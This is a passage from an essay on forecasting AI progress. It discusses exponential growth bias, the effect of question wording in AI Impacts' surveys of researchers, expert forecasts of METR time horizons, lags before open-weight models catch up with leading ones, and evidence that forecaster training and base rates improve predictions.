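The bias also depends on the scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about the same number of points each year since September 2024, so forecasters can extend its trend with a straight line. Forecasting a lag in months doesn't require compounding either. The bias matters when forecasters predict task lengths, computing power or costs directly. Many AI researchers plot these on logarithmic charts, where steady exponential growth looks straight, so they should be less prone to the bias than the public. But Wagenaar and Sagaria's finding that experience didn't help is a reason to check this, and the panel results below don't suggest that experts are immune.

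### Asking for a year or for a probability

The way a question is asked can shift forecasts by decades. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016 about when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are randomly assigned to one of two versions of the question. Some name the years by which they think there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of this, while others give the chance that it will happen within set numbers of years.

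In the 2016 survey, researchers asked for the year when the probability would reach 50% gave a median answer 40 years away. Those asked for the probability within 40 years gave a median of 30%. Random assignment should ensure that the two groups held the same views, so both answers can't be right. With a constant hazard, a 30% chance within 40 years reaches 50% only after 78 years, so changing the question format nearly doubled the apparent wait. The same thing happened with most of the narrower tasks and occupations in the survey, and in AI Impacts' trials with members of the public.

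To get a single forecast, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve reached 50% at 45 years, a compromise between two formats that produced different answers.

The description of the event made an even bigger difference. Other respondents in 2016 forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 122 years. In the 2023 survey, with 2,778 respondents, the forecasts were 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a 69-year gap is hard to justify.

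None of this involves memory of past releases, and nobody has compared the two kinds of question on replication lags. But if the pattern carries over, people asked "When will an open-weight model match Claude Fable 5.2?" will forecast an earlier match than people asked "How likely is an open-weight model to match Claude Fable 5.2 by June?", and they will also feel sooner that the match is late. A forecaster can check for this by answering both questions and seeing whether the answers agree.

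### How AI forecasts have turned out

In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of the year. This is METR's measure of the length of tasks a model can complete, but it requires success in 80% of attempts instead of half. The median forecast was 3 hours 24 minutes. The record on 8 May was already 3 hours 6 minutes.

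The question closes on 31 December, and the record can't fall before then. The median forecast will be too low if the best score rises by more than 18 minutes in the almost eight months after 8 May. A rise of 18 minutes over that period would mean a doubling time of nearly five years. Mozilla calculated a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, though for the easier 50% standard. At that pace, the record would pass 3.4 hours about three weeks after 8 May and reach a little over eight hours by the end of the year.

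Exponential growth bias could explain this number, but so could starting from an outdated record. Suppose an expert knows that the horizon doubles every 5.5 months, but mistakes a seven-month-old record for the current one. That record would be about 76 minutes, and growing it at the correct rate from 8 May to the end of December gives 3.4 hours. Experts who answered before the May result came out may have been using an old figure.

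Any forecast of this kind depends on the elapsed time divided by the doubling time, so an error in either can look like an error in the other. In the table, a model came out 12 months ago and the quantity being forecast has doubled every four months since.

| Forecaster | Believed time since release | Believed doubling time | Estimated growth since release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on both | 12 months | 4 months | 8-fold |
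| Thinks the release is more recent | 8 months | 4 months | 4-fold |
| Thinks progress is slower | 12 months | 6 months | 4-fold |

The last two forecasters give the same answer for different reasons, and each needs a different correction. A researcher could tell them apart by asking separately for the release date, the doubling time and the forecast. The usual surveys and tournaments collect only the forecast. Each question in the Good Judgment Project also included its opening and closing dates, so the results show how well people handle durations when they can see the dates, but don't measure how well they remember dates.

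Forecasts of release dates are easier to interpret because forecasters could easily look up the date of the previous release. The bettors who expected GPT-5 about 11 months too early, and the few Metaculus users who expected GPT-6 eight months too late, probably knew when the previous model had come out but misjudged the interval before the next one.

Few forecasts of the open-weight lag can be checked yet. Alex Stamos's estimate of about six months for Mythos Preview's hacking ability did well, if Fasano and colleagues are right that similar models had arrived by late September. Dborin's forecast of no gap on 3 December was wrong, and it is too early to judge scaling01's forecast of March 2027. Nobody has yet shown skill at forecasting replication lags by the standard of *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023), which defines skill as strong relative performance across many questions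 because luck matters so much on a few.

### Training, base rates and written dates

Training is the remedy with the best evidence. Mellers et al. (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to receive it or not, so the trained group's advantage can't come from keener people choosing to take the course. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% across four years of tournaments. A 10% improvement would lower the average score of 0.30 to 0.27, which is a good result for an hour of training but leaves most of the error in place.

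The training taught people to look for comparison classes and ask how often similar events had happened before (the base rate). It also taught them to extend persistent trends, allow for the passage of time, average several estimates, and use statistical models where they could. All of these apply to AI releases. Participants learned the techniques together, so the overall improvement doesn't show how much base rates or attention to time contributed.

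Training also may not help with the earliest forecasts. Researchers rescored four years of tournament data with time-weighted rules designed to measure foresight, and concluded that training and teamwork might not improve it. Someone planning computer-security defences needs an estimate of the lag soon after the leading model appears, so training that improves forecasts mainly in the last weeks before another model matches it would be of limited use.

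One weakness of base rates here is that forecasters must first choose a comparison class. For GPT-5, different choices of past interval gave dates years apart. The choice is easier for open-weight replication because forecasters have dozens of measured lags, and the broad ones fall between four and seven months. A forecaster who starts from that range and then adjusts for the particular model at least avoids relying on R1 alone.

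Writing down dates takes very little effort, but nobody appears to have tested whether it improves forecasts. The main reason to think it would is that the memory experiments found errors of months in remembered dates, and better results with calendar dates than with "weeks ago". It would also help with a problem Tetlock describes, that people struggle to remember what they thought before they knew the outcome. For example, a forecaster who wrote in January that a match was likely by September could check that record later instead of misremembering the forecast as June.

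He also complains that pundits say "may" and "possibly" so often that nobody can score their predictions. "Overdue" is just as hard to score, since it gives neither a probability nor a deadline. A forecast of "a 60% chance by 1 March" can score poorly, and a forecaster who makes many such forecasts will learn from the results. The volunteers in the tournament got this feedback continuously. Feedback on forecasts of AI releases comes slowly, although *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* could make it possible to identify good forecasters before the outcomes are known.

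Looking up a release date or METR's latest score corrects a mistake about elapsed time, but it doesn't help a forecaster who expects the wrong doubling time. That forecaster needs to calculate the growth instead of imagining it. If the institute's experts had seen the May figure of 3 hours 6 minutes and still answered 3.4 hours for December, they would have been wrong about the growth rate.
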